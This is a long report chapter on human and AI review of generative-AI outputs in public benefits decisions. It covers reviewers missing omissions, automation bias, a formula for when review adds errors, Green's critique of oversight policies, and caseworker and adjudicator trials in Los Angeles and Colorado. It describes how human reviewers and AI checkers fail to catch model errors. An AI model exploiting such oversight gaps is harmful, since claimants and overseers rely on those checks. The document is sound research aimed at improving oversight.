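The official who signed the refusal without opening page 61 had checked the claimant's name, the dates and the regulation. A review that could have changed the result would also have required the official to read the medical evidence, decide what it showed, compare that conclusion with the model's draft, change the draft if the two differed, and record why. The agency would then have had to back the official for making the change. Review can fail at any of these steps, and generative text makes several of them harder.

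### Reading the evidence

A summary can be factually sound and still omit something essential, like the one that left out the clinic's letter (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*). The best measurements of such omissions come from medicine. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) trained a program on summaries that clinicians had written before language models were common, so that it learned which sentences in a patient's notes clinicians usually keep. The program then listed important sentences that AI summaries had left out. Two clinicians reviewed the lists for 25 hospital admissions, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary. The program may have missed other omissions, but the count would have been lower if both clinicians had needed to agree.

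People also miss many errors in subjects they know well. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted mistakes. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the mistakes. They did about as well on omissions as on factual errors, so omissions are not always harder for people to spot. But a doctor has some idea of what a message about a medicine should include. A caseworker reading a one-page summary has less to help them notice an omission, because the claim may not suggest that the claimant sent in a specialist's letter.

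Adding a second model as a checker doesn't solve the problem, because AI checkers often miss omissions. *One note in three* (2026) describes tests in which AI checkers compared AI-written doctors' notes with transcripts of the consultations. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, the checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 at recognising notes with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 at recognising notes with something missing. With an improved prompt, a checker caught 37 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the sound ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and all seven they missed were deletions.

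A benefits agency therefore still needs someone to open the file. Ordinary software can produce a plain list of the documents in it, which would at least show the reviewer that a clinic's letter exists.

### Forming a view before reading the draft

Reviewers find it hard to judge a case independently once they have read the model's answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research on automation bias in aviation, medicine and the military that attributes this problem to limited attention. People tend to look less closely at whatever a machine appears to be handling.

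Having reviewers reach a preliminary decision before they see the model's helps, but it doesn't fully protect them from its mistakes. In an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then received advice from an AI system. In 560 assessments, they changed their estimates to the AI's side of a 25 percent threshold 67 times. The change corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one 38 times. Time pressure did not make these wrong changes more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

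The pathologists were given an estimate. A language model can also supply an argument, and its fluency makes the advice more credible. A draft that states "the evidence does not show that the claimant is unable to work" sounds like the conclusion of someone who has read all the evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations. Explanations that help people check the evidence can reduce this effect, so a draft that cites a page for each claim is safer than one that only argues well. But the citations won't lead the reviewer to evidence the model missed.

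### Changing the result and defending the change

Disagreeing with software usually takes more work than agreeing, as it does for Nevada's appeals referees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

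An agency makes overriding the model more work if it demands written reasons only from staff who do so. It could instead ask all reviewers for a short reason, whether they accept or override the output, that names the documents they relied on. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) propose a similar record in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*. In their design for medication instructions, automatic checks send risky text to a reviewer, who compares it with the source and logs a reason for approving or rejecting it. They have built the system but report no results from users.

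Reviewers also need to know that the agency will support them. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban call for dedicated staff with the time and support to overturn AI decisions, and for continued training so that they keep challenging the software. Without that support, officials have a personal reason to agree with it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that officials may follow a computer's advice to limit their own responsibility. A caseworker who wrongly overrides a refusal can't blame the department's software, as they could if they had wrongly accepted it.

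### When review adds errors

Even a careful reviewer sometimes changes a correct result to a wrong one. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term counts the errors the reviewer misses, and the second counts the errors the reviewer adds. Suppose reviewers catch 60 percent of errors and wrongly change 1 percent of correct outputs. The table shows the results for 10,000 claims.

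| | Model wrong in 5% of claims | Model wrong in 1% of claims |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors before review | 500 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewers miss | 200 | 40 |
| Errors the reviewers add | 95 | 99 |
| Errors after review | 295 | 139 |

Review leaves 205 fewer errors in the weaker model's work but 39 more in the better model's. The reviewers are equally skilled in both cases, but the better model's work contains far fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct results to spoil. Review lowers the number of errors only if the model's error rate, *e*, is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*), where *d* is the share of errors that reviewers correct and *f* is the share of correct results that they make wrong. Here that threshold is about 1.6 percent.

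Claimants as a group still do better with the better model, with 139 errors instead of 295. But the better model weakens the case for checking every claim, though perhaps not the case for checking difficult ones. Suppose 40 of its 100 errors fall among 500 refusals that depend on medical evidence. Reviewing only those refusals would leave about 21 errors among them and 60 among the unreviewed claims. The total of 81 is lower than it would be if reviewers checked every claim or none.

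Counting errors also gives a $20 loss the same weight as the loss of a whole benefit. Suppose each of the 60 errors that reviewers catch is a wrongful refusal of $679 a month, and each of the 99 errors they add costs a household $20 a month. Review then increases the number of errors, but it restores $40,740 a month to households and takes away $1,980. If reviewers instead fix small sums and wrongly refuse whole claims, households can lose more than they regain. An agency can reduce that risk by requiring a second person to agree before a reviewer turns an approval into a refusal.

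Few agencies could fill in this formula for their own staff. They can't calculate *d* or *f* from overrides alone, because they also need to know which results were right. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a similar problem in law, where it is hard to show that automation bias affected a reviewer without knowing what the unbiased outcome would have been. An agency can estimate *d* and *f* by adding old cases with known answers to reviewers' work and planting errors in some of them.

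*EduPanel* (2026) reports a similar test of a language model system that rates teaching videos. Experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10 percent of correct outputs. If benefit reviewers had the same rates and changed every output they doubted, 10,000 claims with 500 errors would have 1,230 errors after review. Reviewers would probably do better, because a caseworker can check the file before changing a draft. Still, when most outputs are correct, false alarms can quickly outweigh the errors caught.

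### Checking less as models improve

The formula treats *d* as fixed, but people check less when they expect fewer mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long it makes sense to keep looking. Each extra minute is less likely than the last to turn up a new error, so a sensible reviewer stops when the likely benefit of another minute no longer justifies the time.

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an error that escapes takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is worthwhile only if the model's error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85 percent. Above that rate, the best amount of checking still lets errors through in 0.85 percent of cases, however good the model is. The reviewer spends about nine minutes on a case and catches 83 percent of the errors when the error rate is 5 percent, but spends less than a minute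 and catches 15 percent when it is 1 percent. The better model therefore saves the agency time without reducing the number of wrong decisions claimants receive.

This result depends on how much an undetected error costs and who estimates that cost. If a benefits agency counts only the hour its staff would spend on an appeal, the threshold rises to 10 percent. The agency would then see no reason to check a model that gets 5 percent of claims wrong, because it has not counted the claimant's missed rent.

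Overconfidence in the drafting model lets more errors past. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers that checked short AI-written briefs against company filings. When the prompt understated the drafting model's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewers checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief. They let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when they had the true rate. No people took part, so the experiment is weak evidence of how caseworkers would behave. Lijo's advice on when to stop checking is still useful. In the example above, an agency would need to check 352 drafts without finding an error before it could be 95 percent confident that the model was good enough.

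### Experiments with predictive models

Most research on how people treat advice from software used predictive models. It is a good guide to people's habits, but it doesn't test whether they notice when something is missing from generated text.

The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants predictions of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In a second experiment, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.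 The pattern did not appear in a third experiment, which tested Dutch civil servants soon after the Netherlands' childcare benefits scandal. The scandal may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

Dutch police officers who tried a mock predictive policing system followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgment, according to *‘Just like I thought’*. Explanations did not affect their trust. Such officers can correct software that seems wrong to them, but they are a poor safeguard when they share its bias. A caseworker who already suspects a claimant of hiding income may be too ready to accept a model's recommendation to refuse the claim.

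Some groups are also more likely than others to follow wrong AI recommendations. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on identification tasks. The odds of following a wrong recommendation were about 60 percent lower for the West Point group. Training may be one reason, but people who attend a military academy differ from the public in other ways. Experiments on the public may therefore be a poor guide to how experienced caseworkers respond.

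A larger study by the European Commission's research centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether overseers correct discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people do sums and play a game about repaying loans, then used the results to train predictive models for hiring and lending. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" models used both and favoured men and Germans.

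The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some worked alone and others received advice from a fair or a generic model. Those who received advice were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants without AI tended to favour women. Those with the fair model did not, and those with the generic model discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model did not remove bias based on nationality.

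Even when a model's advice clearly favoured one applicant, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias. A high override rate does not prove that oversight is good, because people can reject much of a model's advice and still be influenced by its prejudice.

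In interviews for EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The study concludes that individual oversight is not enough, and recommends monitoring the outcomes of decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

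### Green's case against oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, an assumption that Green thinks the evidence contradicts.

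Much of that evidence comes from American courts, where judges see scores that predict a defendant's risk. Judges often override recommendations to release people before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Green also sees a contradiction in adopting a model because it predicts better than an agency's staff, then relying on the same staff to spot its mistakes.

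Green's second argument is that oversight policies legitimise flawed systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless unless it can change sentences, and if it can, it must be good enough to do so. If software needs frequent overrides, the agency should repair it or stop using it.

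The same concern applies to Nevada's contract with Google, which allows one wrong ruling in ten. Legislators would be unlikely to accept that error rate from software that worked alone, but a referee's signature makes it easier to accept.

### Blaming the nearest person

When an automated system fails, the blame often falls on the nearest human, who had little power to prevent the failure, while the people who designed and bought the system escape most of it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person blamed a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

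Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to deploy such a system.

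A caseworker who accepts responsibility for errors under Oregon's review form could be treated the same way. Disciplining the caseworker would not help the next claimant, whose file would go through the same model.

### Green's alternative and the replies to it

Green would require agencies to justify both the software and its oversight before adopting the software. An agency would first consider whether the use is acceptable at all, how much discretion the decision needs, and whether tests show the software is trustworthy. Software could do most of the decision-making if the decision needs little discretion and the software is reliable, but people should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is unreliable. In cases between these two, people should decide unless experiments show the software improves their decisions.

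The agency would also have to show that its staff can do the oversight it proposes. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then experiments with practitioners, then monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the software went into use. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, proposes more narrowly that human oversight be tested, and not relied on if it fails to prevent harm.

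People do sometimes oversee software well. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many mistaken risk scores. Green acknowledges this result but thinks most of the evidence suggests that people oversee software poorly. That evidence, like Huq's, largely concerns predictions rather than facts that a caseworker can check.

Worledge and colleagues tested a language model on this kind of checkable work. Courts in Los Angeles handle thousands of debt cases in which the defendant never responds, and court staff must check that the creditor has proved the debt. The researchers built an assistant that recommends whether each legal requirement has been met and highlights the supporting passages in the case file. In a controlled study of 66 law students, those using the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent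 faster than those without it. Gains were largest on requirements that called for a long document search. The students had more time than the court's attorneys, who average four minutes a case, so the attorneys might rely on the assistant more. Even so, the study provides roughly the evidence Green wants, because it tests people and software together before a court relies on them.

The same research shows that waiting for proof before adopting new software can leave human errors in place. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had already ruled for the creditor, and found that 4 percent had defects serious enough that the creditor should not have won. Green's test requires proof for new software but lets an error-prone human process continue untested. Green's answer is that an agency that rejects one algorithm can still look for other reforms. That is true, but an agency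 without money for more staff may have few reforms to choose from.

Generative AI also weakens one of Green's premises. Green argues that algorithms are unsuitable for discretionary decisions because they follow predetermined rules and can't adapt to unusual circumstances. A language model can respond to a hardship that nobody anticipated, though it may do so inconsistently. The law may still give the decision to an official.

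Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban defend human involvement in individual decisions but concede that it doesn't solve every problem. They state that oversight improves outcomes and limits bias, but they cite only Green for this, and Green argues that it generally does neither. Their stronger argument is that people can take account of circumstances that are missing from the software's data or that it can't interpret. Green doesn't want algorithms to run without people either. The remaining disagreement is over whether an agency may assume that its reviewers will catch errors or must first show that they do. An agency could start to settle this by planting errors in closed files and counting how many its staff find.

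## Trials of language models with benefits staff

Two trials published in March 2026 tested language models and benefits staff together, roughly as Green wants agencies to do before they rely on human oversight. In Los Angeles, researchers gave nonprofit caseworkers advice about SNAP, including some the researchers knew was wrong. In Colorado, state adjudicators used a model to draft questions about unemployment claims. Both trials also had staff do the same work without AI, because a model's value depends on how well they perform without it.

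### Errors and inconsistency in human decisions

People get many benefit decisions wrong. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 44 percent error rate for SNAP denials. It also cites estimates that 20 to 40 percent of decisions in the US Department of Labor's workers' compensation system contain errors.

Neither figure precisely measures how often people lose money they were owed. The SNAP figure comes from USDA's "case and procedural" error rates, which also count faults such as a defective notice sent to a household that did not qualify. The workers' compensation estimate comes from a federal audit that is at least 18 years old. Even so, officials make errors, so a flawless official is the wrong standard for an agency to judge a model against.

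The outcome of a claim also depends on who handles it, a problem that Magesh and colleagues call "benefits roulette". This is partly because the rules are long and hard to learn. Colorado's labour and employment code runs to nearly 400,000 words, and one Californian unemployment adjudicator still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years in the job. When claims surged during the pandemic, the share of unemployment payments that arrived on time fell from 90 percent to 52 percent.

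In USDA's quality control reviews of SNAP cases, common errors by agency staff include disregarding information the household has reported, misapplying a policy, and failing to verify information or follow up on an inconsistency. The Los Angeles researchers built their test from these errors.

### Right and wrong advice in Los Angeles

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations between May and July 2025 for their study *LLMs in social services*. The caseworkers help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. They had about four years' experience on average, and few specialise in SNAP because they cover a dozen or more programmes.

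The researchers had GPT-4 write questions about the errors in the USDA data. Auditors who check SNAP cases for two states revised the questions, and at least two auditors confirmed each answer. This produced a bank of 770 multiple-choice questions on California's version of SNAP. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The answer was yes for an older client receiving Social Security payments and no for a younger client without a disability.

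Each caseworker answered 45 questions. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each one. The researchers had collected right and wrong answers in advance from GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, rather than using a live chatbot. For each question, they chose the most helpful right answer and the most plausible wrong one. This let them set the accuracy of the suggestions each caseworker saw, from 53 to 100 percent.

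The control group got 49 percent of the questions right. Guessing would have scored 20 to 25 percent.

| Suggestions shown | Caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% accurate | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% accurate | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% accurate | 51 | 76% |

Even the weakest chatbots raised the average score, and the best raised it by 27 percentage points. The typical caseworker spent about as long on a question with a suggestion (37 seconds) as without one (38 seconds), although in real use they would also have had to type the question into the chatbot.

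Caseworkers did worse with a wrong suggestion from the chatbot than with no suggestion, which the averages don't show. The researchers had plausible wrong suggestions for only 35 questions, which were harder than the rest. On these, caseworkers got 38 percent right unaided, 73 percent when they saw a right suggestion, and about 19 percent when they saw a wrong one.

Accuracy fell most on easy questions, from 75 percent to about 30 percent, a drop the paper rounds to two-thirds. Most of these caseworkers would have answered correctly if the chatbot had not suggested a wrong answer.

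These results give a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be to help. If a right suggestion adds *g* percentage points to accuracy and a wrong one removes *l*, the chatbot helps only when its share of right suggestions is above *l*/(*g* + *l*). The last column of the table gives this threshold for each level of difficulty.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
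|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

The caseworkers did no better than guessing on hard questions, so almost any chatbot would have helped, but on easy questions a chatbot that was right 80% of the time would have made them slightly less accurate. The figure for easy questions is imprecise because it is based on only four questions. The pattern still makes sense, since advice can hardly improve the answers of someone who already knows them, and wrong advice can mislead that person. An agency could first test which questions its staff already answer well, then use the chatbot only for the others.

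### Why better advice stopped helping

Caseworkers' scores rose with the chatbot's accuracy, but began to level off once that accuracy reached about 80 percent. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot averaged 65 percent, when copying every suggestion would have given them 100 percent. They therefore rejected about a third of its correct suggestions.

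The same caseworkers followed bad advice and turned down good advice because they could not tell which was which. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Caseworkers reported using about 70 percent of the suggestions, with no significant difference between good and bad chatbots. Those who had agreed with the chatbot more often were more likely to agree with it again. Years of experience made little difference.

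The researchers conclude that unused good advice is a much larger problem than bad advice, given how accurate chatbots are likely to become. This is true by a simple count of errors. If 95 of a chatbot's 100 suggestions are correct and caseworkers reject a quarter of those, they miss about 24 correct answers, while at most five wrong suggestions can mislead them. But a caseworker who ignores good advice usually leaves the client no worse off than without the chatbot, while one who replaces a correct answer with a wrong suggestion does leave the client worse off, and the organisation that supplied the chatbot bears some responsibility for that.

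Telling caseworkers to trust the chatbot more would lead them to accept more of its wrong suggestions as well as more of its correct ones. They need a way to tell the two apart, and the researchers think exact quotations from the policy manual might provide one. The suggestions in the trial had no citations. Earlier research found that citations make people trust an answer more, which is only useful if they also read the cited passage. The researchers are now testing whether citations make caseworkers more accurate. They also suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as whether a client is eligible.

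The trial probably makes caseworkers look worse at judging advice than they are in practice. The researchers asked them not to use Google, policy manuals or other tools, so they had to judge suggestions from memory and could not check any they doubted. More than six in ten use Google at least once a day at work, and human oversight of a real claim should involve looking things up.

Inattention may also have played a part. Halfway through, one question told participants to pick an answer they would not normally choose, and 37 percent missed the instruction. The researchers kept these people in the main results because real caseworkers are often distracted too. The participants who missed the instruction scored lower than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

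### The chatbot in daily use

The trial grew out of a real chatbot that the company Nava had built for caseworkers. It retrieves passages from approved sources, answers in plain language and links to the original text. The chatbot answered 85 percent of the trial's multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76 percent when the researchers asked the same questions in open form, as a caseworker would. Its wrong answers to the open questions often dwelt on minor details instead of answering the question.

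*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65 percent of those with access used the chatbot. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week, and use fell over time.

Some caseworkers forgot the chatbot existed because they checked benefits only once or twice a month, according to Nava PBC. Others felt they already knew the answer or preferred official websites. The chatbot also could not list local shelters or hotlines. Some caseworkers worried about passing on outdated rules and wanted to see when each answer was last updated. This concern was reasonable because the 2025 federal law had just removed many refugees and other immigrants from SNAP, and a chatbot using the old manual would have indicated that they could still apply.

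Users had mixed opinions of the chatbot. The pilot's "net promoter score", the percentage of users who would recommend the chatbot to colleagues minus the percentage who would discourage them from using it, was 11. Forty percent would recommend it, which implies that about 29 percent would discourage its use. The answers required a 10th- to 12th-grade reading level, above the recommended 8th grade but below that of the policy manuals. The evidence on whether the chatbot made caseworkers' jobs less burdensome was inconclusive.

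Chen and colleagues report that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an estimated 40 percent on average. This appears to be a relative gain from the trial, where the average score rose by 21 percentage points from a base of 49. It also depends on the mix of chatbots the researchers chose, since more than half of the caseworkers who saw suggestions got them from a chatbot that was at least 96 percent accurate. Nava's own chatbot would have scored between 76 and 82 percent on the sets of questions that caseworkers answered. Based on the trial, a chatbot this accurate should add 8 to 24 percentage points to caseworkers' scores, provided that they use it.

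Nava has since moved on to tools that automate more of the work. *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (Route Fifty, 2026) reports that social workers in California were testing an assistant in March 2026 that fills in part of a benefits application, and that their early feedback was positive. A mistake by this kind of tool goes straight onto the application. Feedback alone may not be a reliable test of the tool, because caseworkers in the Los Angeles trial who liked the suggestions could not tell how accurate they were.

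### Drafting questions in Colorado

The Colorado trial involved adjudicators, the public employees who decide unemployment benefit claims. When someone applies, an adjudicator has to establish why they left their job. The worker and the employer often give different accounts, so the adjudicator sends one or both of them more questions. This can take weeks. Many adjudicators keep their own list of standard questions, which they copy and adapt for each case.

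Magesh and colleagues worked with the state and the US Department of Labor to build a tool for this task. One model reads the claim and suggests topics to follow up, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator chooses among the topics and can add instructions. A second model then drafts the questions, which the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to.

Both models were small versions of LLaMA-3, with 8 billion parameters. The state required claimants' data to stay on computers it controlled, which ruled out the leading commercial models. To improve the drafting model, the researchers trained it on 46,000 examples from the work of the state's most experienced adjudicators, after a larger model had tidied up the writing.

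Eight adjudicators then wrote questions for 200 old claims in which the worker had quit. In the trial's crossover design, each adjudicator used the tool in some weeks and not in others. The researchers could therefore compare each person's work with and without the tool, which matters when adjudicators differ so much. Four adjudicators handled each claim, two with the tool and two without. They produced 788 drafts, slightly fewer than planned because one adjudicator was promoted midway.

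All eight adjudicators found the tool useful and six said they would use it regularly, but only half thought it saved time. On average it saved four seconds a claim, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adjudicators finished a few more of the simplest claims very quickly. On complicated claims, they spent the time saved on editing the draft.

When adjudicators followed up on a claim, they asked an average of 4.3 questions with the tool and 3.8 without it. They followed up on 87 percent of claims either way, so the tool did not lead them to question claims that needed no follow-up. But each extra question makes more work for a claimant or employer, and is worthwhile only if the answer helps.

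Six members of the state's quality assurance team and senior management judged quality by comparing pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them. They also saw drafts the model had written alone and the questions the state had sent when it first handled the claim. The *p*-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no true difference.

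| Drafts compared | Result | Comparisons | *p* |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Adjudicator with the tool, or adjudicator alone | No clear preference | 750 | 0.37 |
| Model alone, or the original questions | Model preferred 54% to 31% | 90 | 0.1 |
| Adjudicator alone, or the original questions | Adjudicator preferred 56% to 26% | 105 | 0.001 |
| Adjudicator with the tool, or model alone | Adjudicator with the tool preferred | 202 | Below 0.001 |

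The paper describes the model as significantly better than the original questions, but the *p*-value of 0.1 does not meet the usual standard of 0.05. More importantly, the adjudicators who worked alone also did better than the original questions, and by a wider margin, so something about the trial had improved everyone's work.

There are several possible reasons. The state chose the adjudicators, who may have been better than average, and they had no backlog to clear. They also knew they were in a study, which can make people more careful. The trial's screen put the details of each claim in one place, which may also have helped. An agency that compared the model only with its old files would have credited the model with an improvement its staff could achieve without it.

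Magesh and colleagues interpret the result more favourably. They argue that real adjudicators have backlogs, so a model that performs like an experienced adjudicator with plenty of time should raise quality during a surge in claims. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it. Hurried adjudicators might also skip editing the drafts, and the reviewers clearly preferred edited drafts to unedited ones.

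### Differences between adjudicators

The tool may have helped some staff more than the average result shows. Two adjudicators said it often helped them find topics they would otherwise have missed. These two wrote weaker questions than their colleagues when working without the tool. When they used it, they asked roughly one more question per claim, the reviewers strongly preferred their assisted drafts, and the gap between them and their colleagues disappeared.

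If this result held up, it would matter for fairness. A tool that helps only weaker adjudicators would make the quality of a claimant's investigation depend less on who handled the file, even if the average stayed the same. But the finding comes from two people, and the researchers grouped adjudicators by how helpful each said the tool had been, not by experience. The paper suggests that such tools may help new staff most, but testing this would require a trial with new staff.

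The Los Angeles results offer some indirect support, since correct suggestions helped most on the questions that people found hardest. They also point to a risk, because the staff who gain the most from good advice are those who know the least, and they are poorly placed to notice when the advice is wrong. A new adjudicator who relies on the model to identify topics may never learn to spot one that it misses.

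The Colorado researchers found little sign of automation bias. Adjudicators used the model's draft unchanged 22 percent of the time and discarded almost all of it only 1 percent of the time. Their edits usually improved the draft. This evidence is weaker than that from the Los Angeles trial because nobody planted errors in the drafts. Some drafts may have been good enough to send unchanged, so the 22 percent could reflect either good judgement or inattention.

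### What carries over to newer models

The Los Angeles results should remain fairly relevant as models improve. A leading model of late 2026 would probably make far fewer mistakes on these questions than GPT-4o did, but the trial covers that possibility because 19 of the caseworkers had a chatbot that was never wrong, and they still rejected many of its answers. Better models will therefore not automatically make staff as accurate as the models.

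The trial is less informative about how habits form, because each caseworker took a single test and did not find out afterwards which suggestions had been right. Someone who uses a good chatbot for a year might learn to trust it, which would raise the plateau but could also make rare errors harder to catch.

The Colorado results depend more on the model tested, which was far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. A stronger model might write questions that need less editing, which could save time. It might also detect contradictions in a claim that an experienced adjudicator would miss. The trial is therefore weak evidence that language models cannot improve this work. Its method will stay useful longer than its findings about the software, because it shows that a state agency can run a blind, randomised test on real files and learn things it could not learn from a satisfaction survey.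 The researchers noticed that software companies' demonstrations, by contrast, dealt almost entirely with speed.

The privacy constraint will also apply to later models. An agency that cannot send claimants' records to an outside company has to use a model it can run itself, so published results for the best commercial models may not apply to the one its staff use.

Neither trial tested a model that decides eligibility. In Los Angeles, caseworkers answered questions about invented clients, and in Colorado, adjudicators wrote questions but did not decide the claims. A wrong refusal can deprive a claimant of the benefit, which is more serious than the extra week of waiting that a poor question may cause. The Colorado researchers did not measure whether the tool reduced wrong decisions, appeals or repeat requests for information, but list these as subjects for future research.

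Nor did either team test whether staff notice omissions, such as a clinic's letter missing from a summary.

### Early attempts to turn benefit rules into code

A language model can also write a program that applies the rules, and people can test that program before it handles any claims. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* describes how two research groups at Georgetown University tried this with models from 2024. They ran four experiments on the SNAP and Medicaid rules of seven states between June 2024 and February 2025.

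In the first experiment, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o general questions about eligibility. The results were mixed, and the public chatbots often risked giving wrong information in a confident tone. In the second, the researchers gave GPT-4o official policy documents to summarise. In the third, they supplied a template of rules and had the model fill in the values for a particular state and programme, with and without the documents. In the fourth, they asked for working code that could determine eligibility.

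The models did best when the instructions were detailed and the rules were simple. They could extract usable rules from a policy if they had the right documents and a good template, but complex rules required outside knowledge and repeated human correction. The researchers concluded that people had to review the output, and that accuracy and fairness should come before efficiency.

These findings are now mainly of historical interest, because models have become much better at writing code. The approach still has a clear advantage for oversight because the finished program is rule-based automation. An official can run it on cases with known answers, such as the USDA household that should receive $679 a month, and a lawyer can compare each rule with the statute.

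The people who check the code have more responsibility than someone reviewing a single claim. The Colorado benefits system that applied more than 900 rules without public comment shows what can happen if they miss a mistake. Code also cannot help a household whose medical costs never reach the program.

### Nevada's appeals tool

Unlike the tools in either trial, Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals drafts the ruling. The state has published much less about how well it works.

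The state turned to AI because of a large backlog from the pandemic. Carl Stanfield, the employment department's chief information officer, told Route Fifty in 2025 that hiring more staff would not necessarily solve the problem, because referees need specialised knowledge of state and federal law. By March 2026 the backlog had subsided, according to The Nevada Independent, but the project continued. The state had spent about $1.1 million of the project's total price of $2.6 million.

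Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the department's entry for a national technology award, calls the early results "nothing short of transformational". It reports that the tool cut decision time by up to 75 percent and significantly improved consistency. It gives no error rate and does not explain how the department measured consistency.

The entry also predates the tool's launch, which the department was still preparing six months later because the tool had been less accurate than the state wanted. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, told The Nevada Independent that getting accurate rulings from the tool had taken much longer than expected. The claimed improvements must therefore have come from tests rather than live appeals.

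The headline figure also makes the time savings look clearer than they are. Without AI, a ruling takes between 10 minutes and several hours. With the tool, drafting takes about five minutes and human review adds 10 to 30 minutes, so a simple appeal could take longer than before. Large savings are possible only on complicated appeals, where a referee has the most evidence to check.

Referees hold the hearings, so a referee who reviews the draft of a case they heard has already listened to the witnesses and may have formed a view. This should make the review better than a typical check of an AI draft. The referee would have a fair chance of noticing misstated testimony, but would be less likely to notice an error about a long document that nobody discussed at the hearing.

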